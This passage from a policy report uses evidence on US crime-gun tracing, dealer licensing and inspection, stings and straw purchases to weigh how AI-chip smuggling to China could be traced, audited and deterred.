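ATF (2026) describes a lead as "a name, a location, a connection to other crimes". The name is usually that of someone who once bought the gun lawfully. That person may be the shooter or a straw purchaser, but may also have sold the gun years ago or lost it to a burglar. Among guns that police found with a known possessor in 2022 and 2023, only about 19 percent were still with the recorded buyer. The gun industry's trade association, NSSF (2024), often quotes ATF's 1998 warning that a trace doesn't suggest a crime by either the dealer or the first buyer.

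ATF also credits traces with a critical part in solving "thousands of crimes per year". Three-quarters of 600,000 requests is 450,000 leads, so even if "thousands" means ten thousand, tracing helps solve one crime for every 45 leads. This doesn't reflect badly on the centre, since a lead takes little effort to produce and many traced guns come from simple possession cases with nothing left to solve. But the 75 percent figure measures how often the records yield an answer, not the share of cases that tracing solves.

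### Solving a single case

ATF's best examples of successful traces come from mass shootings. In July 2022 a gunman killed seven people at a parade in Highland Park, Illinois, and left his gun behind. An urgent trace identified the buyer, Robert Crimo III, whom investigators had not known about, and police arrested him within hours. In January 2023 another gunman killed eleven people in Los Angeles County and fled. California's own system returned no result for a gun from the scene, but an ATF trace identified the suspect, and police found his vehicle the next day.

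These are real successes, although ATF picked them for a leaflet defending the centre. They are also unusual because the trace led directly to the killer. When a gun has passed through a straw purchaser and a street dealer, the trace leads police to the straw purchaser, who has good reason to say the gun was stolen.

Another of ATF's examples is closer to chip smuggling. The case began in 2023 when a Georgia gun dealer reported that young men were paying cash for military-style guns in bulk. Traces then led investigators to other dealers who had sold the same kinds of gun and to more straw purchasers. The investigation covered about 116 guns and exposed a group smuggling them to Mexico under the direction of a man in a Georgia state prison. Prosecutors charged nine people.

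### Finding patterns of supply

A trace that doesn't help a detective solve a case can still be useful when analyzed with thousands of others. In the 1990s ATF persuaded dozens of cities to adopt "comprehensive tracing", in which police request a trace for every crime gun they recover, including guns from cases they have already solved. Analysts can then look for shops, states or buyers that appear unusually often.

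Cook and Braga analysed about 54,000 handguns that such cities submitted in 1999. After adjusting for guns too old to trace, they estimated that 13 percent were less than a year old. A year's sales of new handguns made up less than 3 percent of those in circulation, so new guns were at least four times as common among recovered handguns as among handguns in general. For traced handguns up to three years old where police knew both the original buyer and the person caught with the gun, the two were the same person in only 18 percent of cases. Most of these guns had therefore changed hands soon after leaving the shop.

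The analysis also found that most crime guns in cities with strict gun laws came from other states. Dealers in other states had sold 89 percent of the traced handguns in New York and all of those in Washington, compared with 38 percent across all the cities. Among new handguns in New York, the share was 92.5 percent. This suggests that the guns did not simply arrive over the years as owners moved, since the newest ones would then be mostly local. The flow across state lines has continued. *Interstate Highway Connections and Traced Gun Transfers* counts 526,801 crime guns between 2010 and 2019 that police traced to a purchase in another state.

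### Boston's long record

Boston police have submitted every recovered gun for tracing since January 1991, so the city has one of the longest consistent records. Researchers studied 1,550 guns taken from people aged 21 or under. Of the guns they could trace, 34 percent came from shops in Massachusetts and 32 percent from southern states, mostly along Interstate 95. About 35 percent were no more than three years old, and none of these newer guns was still with its original buyer. Young people on probation said they wanted pistols "new in the box", partly because an older gun might link them to somebody else's shooting.

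In 1996 Boston launched Operation Ceasefire, which combined pressure on violent gangs with a campaign against gun traffickers. ATF's Boston office flagged every handgun with a short time-to-crime and looked for its supplier. Between 1995 and 2003 police and ATF also tried to restore the serial numbers on 910 guns, and they restored and traced about 45 percent. That is much higher than the centre's national rate for such guns, which suggests that many agencies give up too early.

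The share of traced handguns that were three years old or less rose from 32 percent in 1991 to 54 percent in 1996, then fell to 25 percent in 1998 and averaged 18 percent from 1999 to 2011. A statistical model that controlled for existing trends, season, gun crime and the new federal background checks estimated that the operation lowered the share by about 22 percentage points. Fourteen other cities with comprehensive tracing showed no similar change.

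Kleck and Wang dispute much of this research in *The Myth of Big-Time Gun Trafficking*. They suggested that new guns had become scarcer in Boston because burglary had declined, and the two did fall together between 1996 and 2003, with a correlation of 0.89. Braga responded by adding the monthly burglary rate to the model. The estimated effect of the operation hardly changed, and burglary had no significant effect. This answers the burglary objection well, but it doesn't rule out every other change in Boston around 1996 as the cause, and one city is a small sample.

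Traffickers may also have adapted by buying used handguns, which would lower the share of new guns without lowering the total supply. The evaluators credited the sudden fall in youth killings to the pressure on gangs, because the trafficking prosecutions came after the fall. By 2013 the share of new handguns was back to 29 percent. So Boston's traces probably helped cut off one source of guns for about a decade, but nobody has shown that criminals ended up with fewer guns.

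Boston's data also reflected a law in another state, and here too the clearest effect was on where traffickers bought guns. In 1993 Virginia limited each customer to one handgun a month. Among Boston crime handguns from five southern states, Virginia's share was 20 percent of those bought before the law and 8 percent of those bought after it. After Virginia repealed the law in 2012, its share rose from 11 to 18 percent, but this could be chance because the later group had only 65 southern guns.

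### What the critics get right

The oldest complaint about trace data is that traced guns are not a random sample of the guns criminals use. *Clueless* (1999), a law-review article, concludes that it is unwise to base any policy on trace data. ATF's *National Firearms Commerce and Trafficking Assessment* (2023) gives the same warning about the sample and adds that criminals use some guns that nobody traces and that some traced guns were never involved in a crime.

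A gun appears in the trace data only if police recover it and submit it for tracing, and the trace succeeds. Comprehensive tracing removes bias only from the submission step. Cook and Braga guessed that police recovered perhaps a tenth of the guns used in murders in 1999. About 65 percent of the handguns in their data came from offences such as illegal carrying, and under 3 percent from homicides. Police who search many people on the street will therefore recover a different mix of guns from police who don't. ATF treats the guns traced in a city with comprehensive tracing as representative of the guns offenders use there. Cook and Braga are more careful and liken the data to arrest records, which criminologists use because they have nothing better, though they know police priorities shape them.

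A short time-to-crime can also have innocent causes, such as a burglar stealing a gun a month after its owner bought it. *Predicting Short Time-to-Crime Guns* found that California owners had reported the loss or theft of 6.9 percent of the guns that police recovered within a year of sale, compared with 0.8 percent of all guns sold. Reported thefts explain only a small part of these fast recoveries, though many owners never report a theft. New guns may also be overrepresented among recovered guns because people carry them and keep older ones at home. The national median time-to-crime also changes with gun sales. It was 4.2 years in 2017, twice the 2021 low.

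Two common signs of trafficking, a short time-to-crime and recovery outside the state of sale, often point to different guns. ATF found that in 2022 and 2023 the median time-to-crime was 2.1 years for guns recovered in the state where a dealer had sold them, but 4 years for guns that had crossed a state line. An investigator who looks only for guns with a short time-to-crime will miss many that came from other states.

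Some guns cross state lines innocently, for instance when their owner moves and the guns are later stolen. Braga tested this explanation with 1,479 Boston handguns that came from dealers in other states. None appeared in the national database of stolen guns, while 11 percent of a comparable group from Massachusetts dealers did. This is evidence against the innocent explanation, but zero is suspiciously low. Because the database is national, one would expect it to list at least a few guns that were stolen in Georgia or New Hampshire and then driven to Boston.

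Kleck and Wang argue that high-volume trafficking is extremely rare, that the average trafficker handles fewer than a dozen guns, and that known traffickers move a negligible number of guns compared with the number thieves steal. They compared fifty large cities in 2000 and judged that most supposed signs of trafficking have little validity, except possibly removed serial numbers. Measured by removed serial numbers, trafficking was more common where guns were scarce, but it had no measurable effect on how often killers used guns.

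In reply, Braga points to 1,530 ATF trafficking investigations from 1996 to 1998, which involved more than 84,000 diverted guns, about 21,000 of them in just two cases. Yet 61 percent of the cases involved twenty guns or fewer, so both sides agree that the typical trafficker operates on a small scale. Braga also cites a prison survey in which only 4 percent of men who had carried a gun during their crime had stolen it themselves. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 70 percent who got their guns from friends, relatives or street sellers may well have received ones that someone else had stolen.

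The two sides are fairly close on where crime guns come from. Cook (2018), in *Gun Markets*, accepts that most come from the stock already in private hands. They disagree about whether cutting off the supply of new guns helps when so many old ones are available. Kleck and Wang found no benefit, and Braga concedes that the effect on violence remains unclear. Better evidence has been slow to emerge, partly because Congress has restricted the release of trace data since the early 2000s. Laqueur, McCort and colleagues (2023), in *Trends and Sources of Crime Guns in California*, blame those limits for the lack of detailed research beyond the local level.

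The supply of old stock is a much smaller problem for chips than for guns. A twenty-year-old pistol can replace a new one in a robbery, but a chip from 2016 is a poor replacement for a new one in a data centre. If tracing closed one route for new chips, smugglers could look for another, but they could not fall back on a vast stock of old chips.

### Tracing across borders

A trace can also begin abroad. By late 2025, agencies in 52 countries were using eTrace to trace guns from the United States. Mexico is the best-known case, because it has almost no legal gun shops and a large supply of illegal guns. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2021 that about 70 percent of the guns Mexico recovered and submitted for tracing between 2014 and 2018 came from the United States. Mexico doesn't submit every gun, so the figure will be too high if its officials mainly submit guns that look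 American. These traces identify the American shop and buyer and the Mexican crime scene, but not the smuggler.

ATF can compel only American businesses to answer. For other weapons, governments rely on the International Tracing Instrument, which the United Nations adopted in 2005. Under it, states agree to mark small arms, keep manufacturing records for at least 30 years and other records for at least 20, and answer one another's trace requests. These commitments are political and not legally binding. A government can withhold information on grounds such as national security, and it faces no deadline comparable to the American 24-hour one.

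Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that documents weapons in war zones, works without any legal power. Its investigators photograph the markings on weapons that local forces have captured, then write to manufacturers and governments to ask who bought them. Recipients can choose not to answer, but a clear photograph and a cooperative manufacturer can be enough to start a trace. In 2017 the organisation described an anti-tank weapon that had gone from a factory in the European Union to the United States, then to an armed group in Syria, and on to Islamic State fighters in Iraq within about two months.

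### What could start a chip trace

American officials rarely obtain a chip in China, and Chinese police won't send them serial numbers, so a chip trace would have to start some other way.

| Starting point | What investigators would have | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Seizure by customs or police outside China | The chip itself | Covers only the routes that officials already watch |
| Undercover purchase from a grey-market seller | The chip itself | Expensive, and risky for the buyer |
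| Sales listing or photograph | At best, a readable label | The seller can hide or fake the label |
| Request for repair or technical support | An identifier that reaches the maker directly | Owners of smuggled chips can go elsewhere |

A seizure of AI chips is the closest equivalent to police recovering a gun. A customs officer in Singapore or Malaysia who opens a crate of servers can read the identifiers stored in the chips as well as those printed on the stickers. But seizures often happen before the goods reach China, so someone still has to prove where they were going.

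Undercover purchases would give investigators better evidence about the market as a whole. A buyer could order from many sellers and trace whatever arrived, without waiting for smugglers to make a mistake. Chips sell for tens of thousands of dollars each, so a few dozen purchases would cost about a million dollars, which is small compared with the value of the trade. However, the buyers might face harsh penalties under Chinese law, and sellers would grow wary of strangers.

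Listings and photographs are easy to collect. Grey-market sellers advertise openly, and a buyer who wants proof that a server exists may ask for a picture of its label. Sellers would probably start to blur the numbers on labels once they knew that somebody was reading them. A copied label is a worse problem, because the trace would lead to an innocent company that still has the genuine server. Investigators should treat a number from a photograph as a reason to check whether that company still has its server. If it does, the duplicate number is evidence that someone is forging labels.

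The maker may be in the best position to notice a diverted chip. When an owner returns a faulty module under warranty or asks for technical help, the maker can compare the identifier with its sales records without involving the police. However, makers earn money from every chip, so they have little commercial reason to look for customers they should not have had. This method would work better if the law required makers to check and to report mismatches.

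Finding an AI chip in China would prove more than recovering a gun usually does. A pistol found in Boston may have arrived legally, so researchers rely on weak clues of trafficking, such as time-to-crime. But if a chip model has always needed a US licence for export to China, and nobody had a licence for that unit, its presence there shows that somebody diverted it. This doesn't apply to older models that Nvidia sold there lawfully.

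Chip smuggling also seems to be more concentrated than gun trafficking. Most of the diverted chips in Epoch AI's list come from two cases, whereas most gun cases involve a handful of guns. That makes each chip trace more valuable. Suppose one smuggling ring supplies 30 percent of the chips on the grey market, and investigators trace ten random chips. The chance that none of them came from that ring is 0.7^10, or less than 3 percent. Real sightings would not be random, and careful rings would be harder to spot. Even so, a few dozen good traces might reveal the main smuggling routes, although it took thousands of guns to see the trafficking patterns in Boston.

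### Who would have to answer

A chip trace would begin with the designer, which would name the server maker that received the chip. The server maker would have to say which server the chip went into and who bought it, and the questions would continue down the chain to a data centre. The trace could continue past the first sale, where gun traces stop, but only if each business can connect the chip to its own sale. If the server maker recorded only the number on the outside of the server, the trace would end with the server maker.

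BIS has power over the American companies at the start of this chain. US export rules already require exporters to keep records for five years, though not in a form designed for tracing single chips. BIS would find it much harder to make a reseller in Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates answer a trace request. The reseller's government could pass a law requiring it to answer, or the chip maker could require answers in its sales contracts and stop supplying anyone who ignored a request. ATF's experience suggests the contracts could work, since licensed gun dealers, who risk losing their licenses, nearly always reply.

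Shell companies make chips hard to trace because they are set up to disappear. An American gun dealer who closes has to send the files to ATF, but when a shell company in Kuala Lumpur dissolves, nobody takes over its files. A chip trace therefore can't depend on asking the last buyer. The seller would have to record who the buyer was, where the chips were going and who paid for them, and store that record where it would survive if both companies closed. Cook and Braga proposed a modest version of this for guns, in which dealers would report the serial number of every gun they sold but keep the buyer's name in their own files. ATF would then know at once which shop to ask, without holding a list of gun owners.

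## Licensing and inspecting sellers

An American gun trace usually ends at a shop's sales record, so the trace's value depends on how well the shop kept that record. The shop also decides whether to serve a customer who seems to be buying for someone else. The federal government tries to influence both record-keeping and these decisions by requiring dealers to hold a licence. ATF can inspect dealers and revoke their licences.

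### What a licence requires

Dealers must log every gun they acquire or sell. For ordinary customers, they must also check an identity document, run a background check and keep a signed federal form that describes the buyer and the gun. They must tell ATF about anyone who buys several handguns within a few days, report stolen or missing guns, answer trace requests, and let inspectors in during business hours.

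ATF rarely refuses an applicant. According to ATF's *Facts and Figures for Fiscal Year 2025*, which covers October 2024 to September 2025, investigators completed 8,562 inspections of licence applicants. They approved 6,347 and denied 14. The other 2,201 applicants withdrew or gave up, some probably because they expected a refusal.

ATF later conducts compliance inspections, in which an investigator compares a dealer's log with the guns on hand and the forms on file. If a pistol logged as in stock is missing, someone may have stolen it or sold it without a record. A customer whose name keeps appearing on the forms may be a straw purchaser.

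Federal law generally allows one routine inspection of each dealer a year, but ATF inspects far less often. In fiscal 2025, its 722 investigators carried out 8,472 compliance inspections. Businesses held about 78,000 of the active licences, and collectors held the other 50,000. At that rate of inspection, the average business would be inspected about once every nine years.

### How often inspectors find violations

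*Trump's ATF Boasts of "Wins" After "Shift in Priorities"* (2026), published on Everytown's site Smoking Gun, reports that ATF found violations at 44 percent of the 8,472 dealers it inspected. ATF's figures confirm the number of inspections, but the violation rate depends on what one counts.

| Outcome of inspection | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No violations | 5,207 (54%) | 4,604 (54%) |
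| Report of violations | 1,689 (17%) | 1,553 (18%) |
| Warning letter | 721 (7%) | 677 (8%) |
| Warning conference | 214 (2%) | 547 (6%) |
| Licence surrendered or business closed | 1,488 (15%) | 881 (10%) |
| Revocation | 195 (2%) | 83 (1%) |
| Other | 182 (2%) | 127 (1%) |
| Total | 9,696 | 8,472 |

For 2025, the reports, warnings and revocations add up to 2,860 inspections, or 34 percent. Reaching 44 percent requires adding the 881 dealers who surrendered their licences or closed. Some of them must have had violations, since surrendering a licence is one way to avoid losing it, but others may have retired. About 54 percent of inspections ended in a finding of no violations, so the true violation rate is between 34 percent and about 46 percent.

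Violations also vary greatly in seriousness, and the citation totals don't separate the serious from the trivial. A sale missing from the log can stop a trace, while a blank box on a form may have no effect. The most common citation in 2025, with 40,763 instances, was for failing to keep an accurate, complete and timely log. That is almost five times the number of inspections, so ATF evidently counts many faulty entries at a single shop. The second most common, with 31,006 instances, was for forms that dealers had not completed properly.

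### How a dealer loses a licence

ATF can start revoking a licence over a single violation if it can prove that the dealer broke the rule wilfully. Broadly, this means that the dealer knew the rule and disregarded it, so a written warning from an earlier inspection is useful evidence. NSSF's *Compliance Unveiled* (2026) lists the violations that ATF's current policy names as possible grounds for revocation. They include knowingly selling to a straw purchaser or to someone legally barred from owning a gun, falsifying records, refusing to run background checks, and repeatedly ignoring trace requests.

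Revocation is rare. *Smoking Gun* describes it as the end of a process that often gives dealers several chances to correct problems. The 195 revocations in 2024 were the most in over two decades, but they affected less than 0.25% of licensed dealers.

Published counts of license revocations for 2025 differ. ATF lists 83 after compliance inspections. Cekada (2026) gave 89 in *Questions for the Record from Senator Lee for Robert Cekada*, written before he became ATF's director. The larger number may include six revocations that ATF lists separately. According to Smoking Gun, ProPublica counted 56 in 2025, down from 183 the year before. ProPublica seems to have used calendar years, which would explain most of the gap, because fiscal 2025 began in October 2024, when ATF still had a stricter policy.

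### Whether a few dealers supply most crime guns

In 1998, 1.2 percent of licensed retailers, or about a thousand shops, accounted for 57 percent of the guns ATF traced. Inspecting those shops would not necessarily deal with most of the problem, because trace counts depend partly on sales volume. A shop that sells 10,000 guns a year will have more of them traced than a shop that sells 50, even if both are equally careful. Gun sales were also highly concentrated. Around that time, about 15 percent of retailers made 80 percent of the requests for background checks. The National Rifle Association argued that a dealer's trace count reflected only sales volume.

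*Risk factors among handgun retailers for frequent and disproportionate sales of guns* (Wintemute, Cook and Wright, 2005) tested that argument with California's sales records. The study covered the 421 retailers that sold at least 100 handguns a year between 1996 and 2000, and checked 781,475 sales against later traces. Police had linked 3,426 of those handguns to violent or gun-related crimes, including illegal possession. If all the handguns had been equally likely to be linked to such crimes, the chance for each would have been 0.44 percent.

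Forty-seven of the 421 retailers had more crime-linked handguns than chance could easily explain. They made 17.9 percent of sales but accounted for 46.1 percent of the crime-linked handguns. At the average rate, their sales would have produced about 600 such guns, but the total was about 1,600. Chance alone might put as many as 21 retailers past the 5 percent threshold, but it would not produce an excess that large.

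The study therefore shows that sales volume doesn't explain everything. It doesn't show that the 47 retailers were dishonest, because they may have attracted riskier customers through no fault of their own. One clue is that the rate of crime-linked handguns was 43 percent higher for each extra percentage point of attempted sales that the state blocked because the buyer was legally barred. Local crime rates had little predictive value once the model included the retailers' own characteristics, which weakens the argument that a shop was merely in a high-crime area.

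More recent data show a milder pattern. Laqueur and colleagues found that 10 percent of California's dealers accounted for 95 percent of crime guns between 2010 and 2021, but after adjusting for sales volume, about 12.5 percent of dealers accounted for close to 25 percent. Among guns that police recovered within a year of sale, the share sold by a quarter of dealers fell from half for guns sold in 2010 to 35 percent for those sold in 2019. California officials credit their efforts to shut down "dirty dealers" for the decline, though the researchers didn't test that explanation.

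A regulator can still use such differences to choose which dealers to inspect. In another California analysis, *Purchaser, firearm, and retailer characteristics associated with crime gun recovery*, handguns were more likely to be recovered as crime guns if a larger share of the dealer's recent sales had already been recovered that way. The useful measure is crime guns per gun sold, and the 1998 statistic leaves out the number of guns sold.

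### When one store changed what it sold

The best-known test of whether a seller's conduct matters took place in Milwaukee. Before May 1999, one store had sold more than half of the guns that police there recovered from criminals soon after retail sale. On 9 May, a local newspaper reported that the store led the country in crime guns. The next day, the store stopped selling the small, cheap handguns popular with criminals.

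Researchers evaluated the change in 2006 with an interrupted time series. This method counts an outcome at regular intervals before and after a change, estimates the earlier trend, and asks whether the later counts depart from it. A simple version is:

log(expected count) = a + b × time + c × after

Here "after" is 0 before the change and 1 from then on, b is the existing trend, and e^c − 1 is the proportional effect of the change. If c were −0.58, for example, the count would be 44 percent below the trend. A plain before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute any decline already under way to the store.

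The study counted guns that police recovered from criminals within a year of sale. Recoveries of new, small, cheap handguns from this store fell by 96 percent, and recoveries of all its new guns fell by 73 percent. The flow of new trafficked guns from all sellers to Milwaukee's criminals fell by 44 percent. This citywide figure matters most because the store's numbers would also have fallen if its worst customers had gone elsewhere.

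Some of the trade probably moved to other dealers. When the researchers studied Milwaukee again in 2012, with data covering more years, they found that diverted guns from other dealers rose by 43 percent while the store was following its new policy. Such displacement of trade from one seller to another can cancel some or all of a measure's benefit, and a study of one seller can't detect it.

The two sets of results are hard to reconcile. Suppose the store had supplied 60 percent of the new guns reaching criminals. If its supply fell by 73 percent and everyone else's rose by 43 percent, the citywide total would fall by only about 27 percent. The studies covered different periods, so their numbers shouldn't be expected to match, but the net benefit may well have been smaller than 44 percent.

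The later study also found that the store's own diverted guns rose by 203 percent after Congress gave dealers new protections in 2003, including limits on the release of trace data. If that increase started from the reduced level in the first study, it would have brought diverted guns back to about 80 percent of their original level. They fell when the store came under public scrutiny and rose when the scrutiny eased, which suggests more strongly than the fall alone that publicity was restraining the store.

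This evidence still comes from only one city. Other changes in Milwaukee at the same times could have contributed, and comparison cities can rule out only changes that affected them too. The store also sold an unusually large share of the city's new crime guns. In a city where the largest source sells 5 percent of them, the same reform could hardly have cut the total by 44 percent.

Later reporting describes a similar pattern after the store, which became known as Badger Guns, eventually reopened as Brew City and tightened its standards. The Dalton Daily Citizen's *How the nation's most notorious crime-gun store cleaned up its act* reports that criminals then used more guns from other shops, including chain retailers.

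### Undercover stings and state oversight

The Milwaukee store changed voluntarily, but police can also put pressure on dealers. In November 1998, undercover officers in Chicago caught many of the dozen dealers who were the city's largest sources of crime guns making "blatantly illegal gun sales", according to Webster (2003). Prosecutors charged several of them. Authorities also ran stings in Detroit and Gary, Indiana, and suspect dealers were sued in all three cities.

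*Effects of undercover police stings of gun dealers* (Webster, Bulzacchelli and colleagues, 2006) used an interrupted time series to compare Chicago, Detroit and Gary, which had stings, with cities that did not. In Chicago, the flow of new guns to criminals fell abruptly by 46.4 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 30.5 to 58.6 percent). The flow declined gradually in Detroit and did not change significantly in Gary. The comparison cities showed no change that coincided with the stings in Chicago and Detroit.

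Evidence from three cities is stronger than evidence from one, though the results were mixed. The abrupt fall in Chicago is the most persuasive result because few other causes would produce a sudden drop at that moment. Detroit's slow decline could more easily have had another cause. The study also can't separate the effect of the stings from that of the lawsuits and publicity that came with them. If dealers mainly feared a lawsuit, stings without lawsuits might achieve less.

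A 2009 study compared 54 cities at one point in time, using trace data, state laws and a survey of police practices. It counted a gun as trafficked if police recovered it within a year of purchase, unless the criminal was also its legal buyer (Medical Xpress, 2009). Strong regulation and oversight of dealers were associated with significantly less trafficking of guns within a state, as was regulation of private handgun sales. Everytown's *The Life-Saving Promise of State Gun Dealer Licensing* reports a 64 percent difference for dealer oversight.

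This evidence is weaker than the Chicago result, because states that supervise dealers closely differ from other states in many ways. For example, laws that let officials refuse a handgun permit at their discretion also seemed to reduce trafficking in this study, but that association disappeared once the researchers controlled for local gun ownership. They controlled for ownership when estimating the other effects too, but could not measure every difference between states.

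The outcome measure also excluded guns from other states. New York City had some of the least in-state trafficking, but most of its traced handguns came from dealers in other states. Close supervision may have stopped New York's dealers from supplying criminals while dealers in other states took over much of that business.

### What ATF ended in 2025

For 25 years ATF used traces to choose which dealers had to report their used guns, through a programme called Demand Letter 2. From February 2000 it sent the letter to any dealer with at least 10 guns traced to it in a year, counting only guns that police had recovered within three years of sale. In 2018 it raised the threshold to 25. Recipients had to report the make, model, serial number and acquisition date of the used guns they had taken in over the previous year, then file quarterly updates.

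The letter was therefore both a warning and a way to trace used guns. If police later recovered one of the reported guns, ATF knew which shop to ask about its buyer. Smoking Gun's *ATF Stops Monitoring Dealers Who Sell the Most Crime Guns* (2025) reports that this information helped ATF trace more than 190,000 guns between 2000 and 2021, including 17,396 in 2021.

In June 2025 NSSF announced that the programme was ending. Its statement, in The Outdoor Wire's *NSSF Confirms ATF Demand 2 Program is Ending* (2025), argued that activists used the list to "name-and-shame" shops for crimes they had no part in. As an example of an innocent dealer, it cited Washington's police department, which was briefly the only licensed dealer in the city and processed gun transfers for residents. The department had to file the reports because criminals later misused guns it had lawfully transferred.

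ATF calls the change a pause. Michigan Public's *Gun control group sues ATF over records release* reports that Cekada told Congress the pause would let ATF evaluate the programme, and that advocacy groups had mischaracterised it and tried to evade limits on disclosure. Supporters of the programme reply that ATF has lost a way to trace used guns and to monitor the dealers who most need monitoring. They point out that ATF had previously cited many of the roughly 1,500 recipients for breaking federal gun laws. Smoking Gun adds that some of the country's largest retailers never received the letter in 2022 or 2023, and credits their precautions against straw purchases. This is evidence that sales volume alone does not explain who received the letter, although large chains may also sell a different mix of guns.

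A threshold of 25 guns treats large sellers unfairly, because it is 5 percent of sales for a shop that sells 500 guns a year but only 0.25 percent for one that sells 10,000. ATF could have fixed this by setting the threshold as a percentage of sales. Ending the programme also ended the reports on used guns, which were useful whether or not the dealer had done anything wrong.

The second change came in 2021, when the Biden administration adopted what people called the zero-tolerance policy. Under it, ATF would normally revoke the licence of a dealer who wilfully committed any of five serious violations, such as selling without a background check. In fiscal 2022 ATF revoked three times as many licences as in the year before, while inspecting a similar number of shops (The Trace, 2024).

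The Trump administration announced in April 2025 that it was repealing the policy, and replaced it in May. ATF (2025) said the old policy had penalised some dealers for simple mistakes, such as forgetting to put their licence number on a form. Investigators must now consider the dealer's intent, history and efforts to correct problems, and whether the business threatens public safety. NSSF, an industry group, made the same complaint in The Outdoor Wire's *ATF 'Zero-Tolerance' Report Shows Imperative of Trump's Decision to Ditch Policy*, objecting to treating errors that inspectors had marked for correction as if they were deliberate crimes.

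Gun-control groups saw the zero-tolerance policy for gun dealers as an important tool against straw purchases and trafficking, as Fidelity's *US Justice Department repeals Biden-era 'zero tolerance' policy for gun dealers* reports. They also object that ATF has let former dealers return to business. CNN found nearly a dozen shops that had lost their licences for serious violations and were selling guns again.

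As written, the old policy covered only wilful violations, so no dealer should have lost a licence over an honest mistake. The dispute is about how readily ATF inferred wilfulness, which can't be judged from totals. The totals also don't show that strictness made dealers more careful. According to NSSF, the share of inspections with no violations was 53.4 percent in 2023, 53.7 percent in 2024 and 54.3 percent in 2025. But ATF chooses which dealers to inspect, so a change in the mix of shops it visited could hide a change in dealers' behaviour.

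The new policy has most clearly changed what happens after an inspection. Between fiscal 2024 and 2025, license revocations fell by more than half, while warning conferences, at which officials discuss violations with the dealer, rose from 214 to 547.

### Chip sellers and the Supermicro case

A company does not need a US licence to become a reseller of AI chips. It needs a licence from BIS only to export a restricted chip to a restricted destination or buyer. A gun dealer's duties, by contrast, apply to every sale. Export licensing does little to stop a seller who hides the real destination, because that seller never applies for a licence.

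The Supermicro case concerns people at the top of the supply chain, including the company's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw. Prosecutors allege that the Southeast Asian buyer ordered the servers as if for its own use so that others could send them on to China. At least $510 million of the $2.5 billion in servers, about a fifth, allegedly went to China.

The alleged scheme depended on deceiving both the manufacturer and the government. A real customer had placed the orders, so the sales records would have looked normal, and the replica servers were allegedly meant to deceive anyone who came to check. No court has yet decided whether this account is true.

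The allegation is more like a gun wholesaler's founder helping a trafficker than a shop assistant being careless. Supermicro would surely have qualified for a seller's licence, just as it qualified to buy Nvidia's chips. A licence would have helped only if it came with inspections by people the alleged conspirators could not influence or fool.

### Licensing chip distributors

Licensing looks more promising against small resellers. CNAS expected many smugglers to buy modest lots through third countries, and a regulator currently has no list of the companies that sell such lots. A licensing system would create that list, and it could also require each seller to log every chip by its internal identifier, keep the log if the business closed, and open its stock to inspection. A shell company posing as a reseller would then have to show an inspector a warehouse, named owners and past sales.

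The main danger would be displacement. If Malaysia licensed its distributors and a neighbouring country didn't, smugglers could switch to the neighbour, much as Milwaukee's gun buyers could try another shop. Displacement would be easier to limit with chips than with guns because so few companies make chips. If Nvidia and the large server makers supplied only licensed distributors, unlicensed sellers would struggle to get new stock, though they could still buy from other sellers or from data centres. Sales contracts could impose this restriction even where no law required it.

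The gun evidence also suggests comparing the rates at which sellers' chips are diverted when choosing which sellers to inspect. Suppose investigators trace 50 diverted chips to a distributor that sold 100,000 and 20 to one that sold 1,000. The second has fewer traces but a rate 40 times as high. However, investigators find few diverted chips, so they would need other signs of risk as well, because a single discovery can greatly change a small seller's rate.

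California's measure of blocked sales would be informative for chip distributors only if an outside body ran the checks. A distributor whose would-be customers often fail screening may be attracting smugglers, but a dishonest one that did its own screening could report that every customer had passed. In California, the state recorded the refusals, not the dealer.

A threat to revoke a licence would be credible against a small distributor, whose customers could buy elsewhere, but much less so against a major server maker, because many lawful data centres depend on its deliveries. A regulator would therefore need penalties between a warning and revocation, such as suspending sales to one region or requiring an outside monitor for a year. Enforcement can also weaken without any change in the law, as it did when a new administration cut ATF's revocations by more than half.

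### Accredited auditors

Governments could also increase inspection capacity by accrediting private auditors to check chip sellers and their customers. ATF has hundreds of investigators but still inspects the average gun business only about once in nine years, and BIS would have to inspect companies in many countries. Private auditors could visit more often, and sellers could pay for the visits through a fee.

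Chip sellers shouldn't choose their own auditors, because an auditor who depends on a seller for future work has a reason to overlook problems. Gun dealers don't choose their inspectors. A regulator could assign auditors at random, pay them from a common fund and send its own staff to repeat a few audits. It could also withdraw accreditation from any auditor who missed an obvious problem.

Auditors don't have to examine every machine if they use a good random sample. If a fifth of a customer's servers had gone to China, an auditor who checked 20 at random would have a 1 − 0.8^20 chance, or almost 99 percent, of picking at least one that was missing. But the calculation holds only if auditors check the chips and not just the labels, and the customer doesn't know the sample in advance.

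Of the measures studied for guns, stings may be the cheapest to copy for chips. Investigators could pose as a new company that wants several hundred restricted chips, can't explain where it will install them, and offers to pay extra if the seller asks no questions. A careful seller would refuse, and if a seller agreed, the investigators would not have to complete the purchase. BIS would need help from local authorities to run stings abroad, but a chip maker could include the right to test its distributors in their contracts. Chicago's experience suggests that the results should be public, so that untested sellers know they could be next.

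## Screening buyers for straw purchases and shell companies

A gun dealer can check every customer, keep perfect records and still supply criminals, because a customer may be buying for someone else. Chip sellers face the same problem when a shell company orders chips for a buyer it doesn't mention.

### Why a background check passes a straw purchaser

Suppose a man with a felony conviction wants a pistol. He gives his girlfriend $600 and sends her into a shop. The dealer checks her ID and submits her details to the FBI or a state agency, which searches for convictions, court orders and other legal bars. She has none, so she passes, buys the pistol and gives it to her boyfriend in the car park. The check correctly found that she could own a gun, but nobody checked the man who would end up with it.

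On the federal sales form, the customer must also declare that she is the actual buyer. Lying about this is a crime, and since 2022 straw purchasing has been a separate federal offence, usually with a maximum sentence of 15 years. But the dealer can't look up whether the declaration is true, and at most may notice that somebody else chose the gun or supplied the cash.

Straw purchasers were involved in 3,305 of the trafficking investigations that ATF opened between 2017 and 2021, or 39.5 percent of the 8,373 cases in which agents identified how the guns were diverted, according to ATF's *Firearm Trafficking Investigations Updates and New Analysis*. Unlicensed private dealers were involved in slightly more, 3,404, and some cases involved both. Most straw purchasing is small-scale. Straw purchase cases averaged 11.4 guns, compared with 57.3 for the few cases that involved a corrupt licensed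 dealer.

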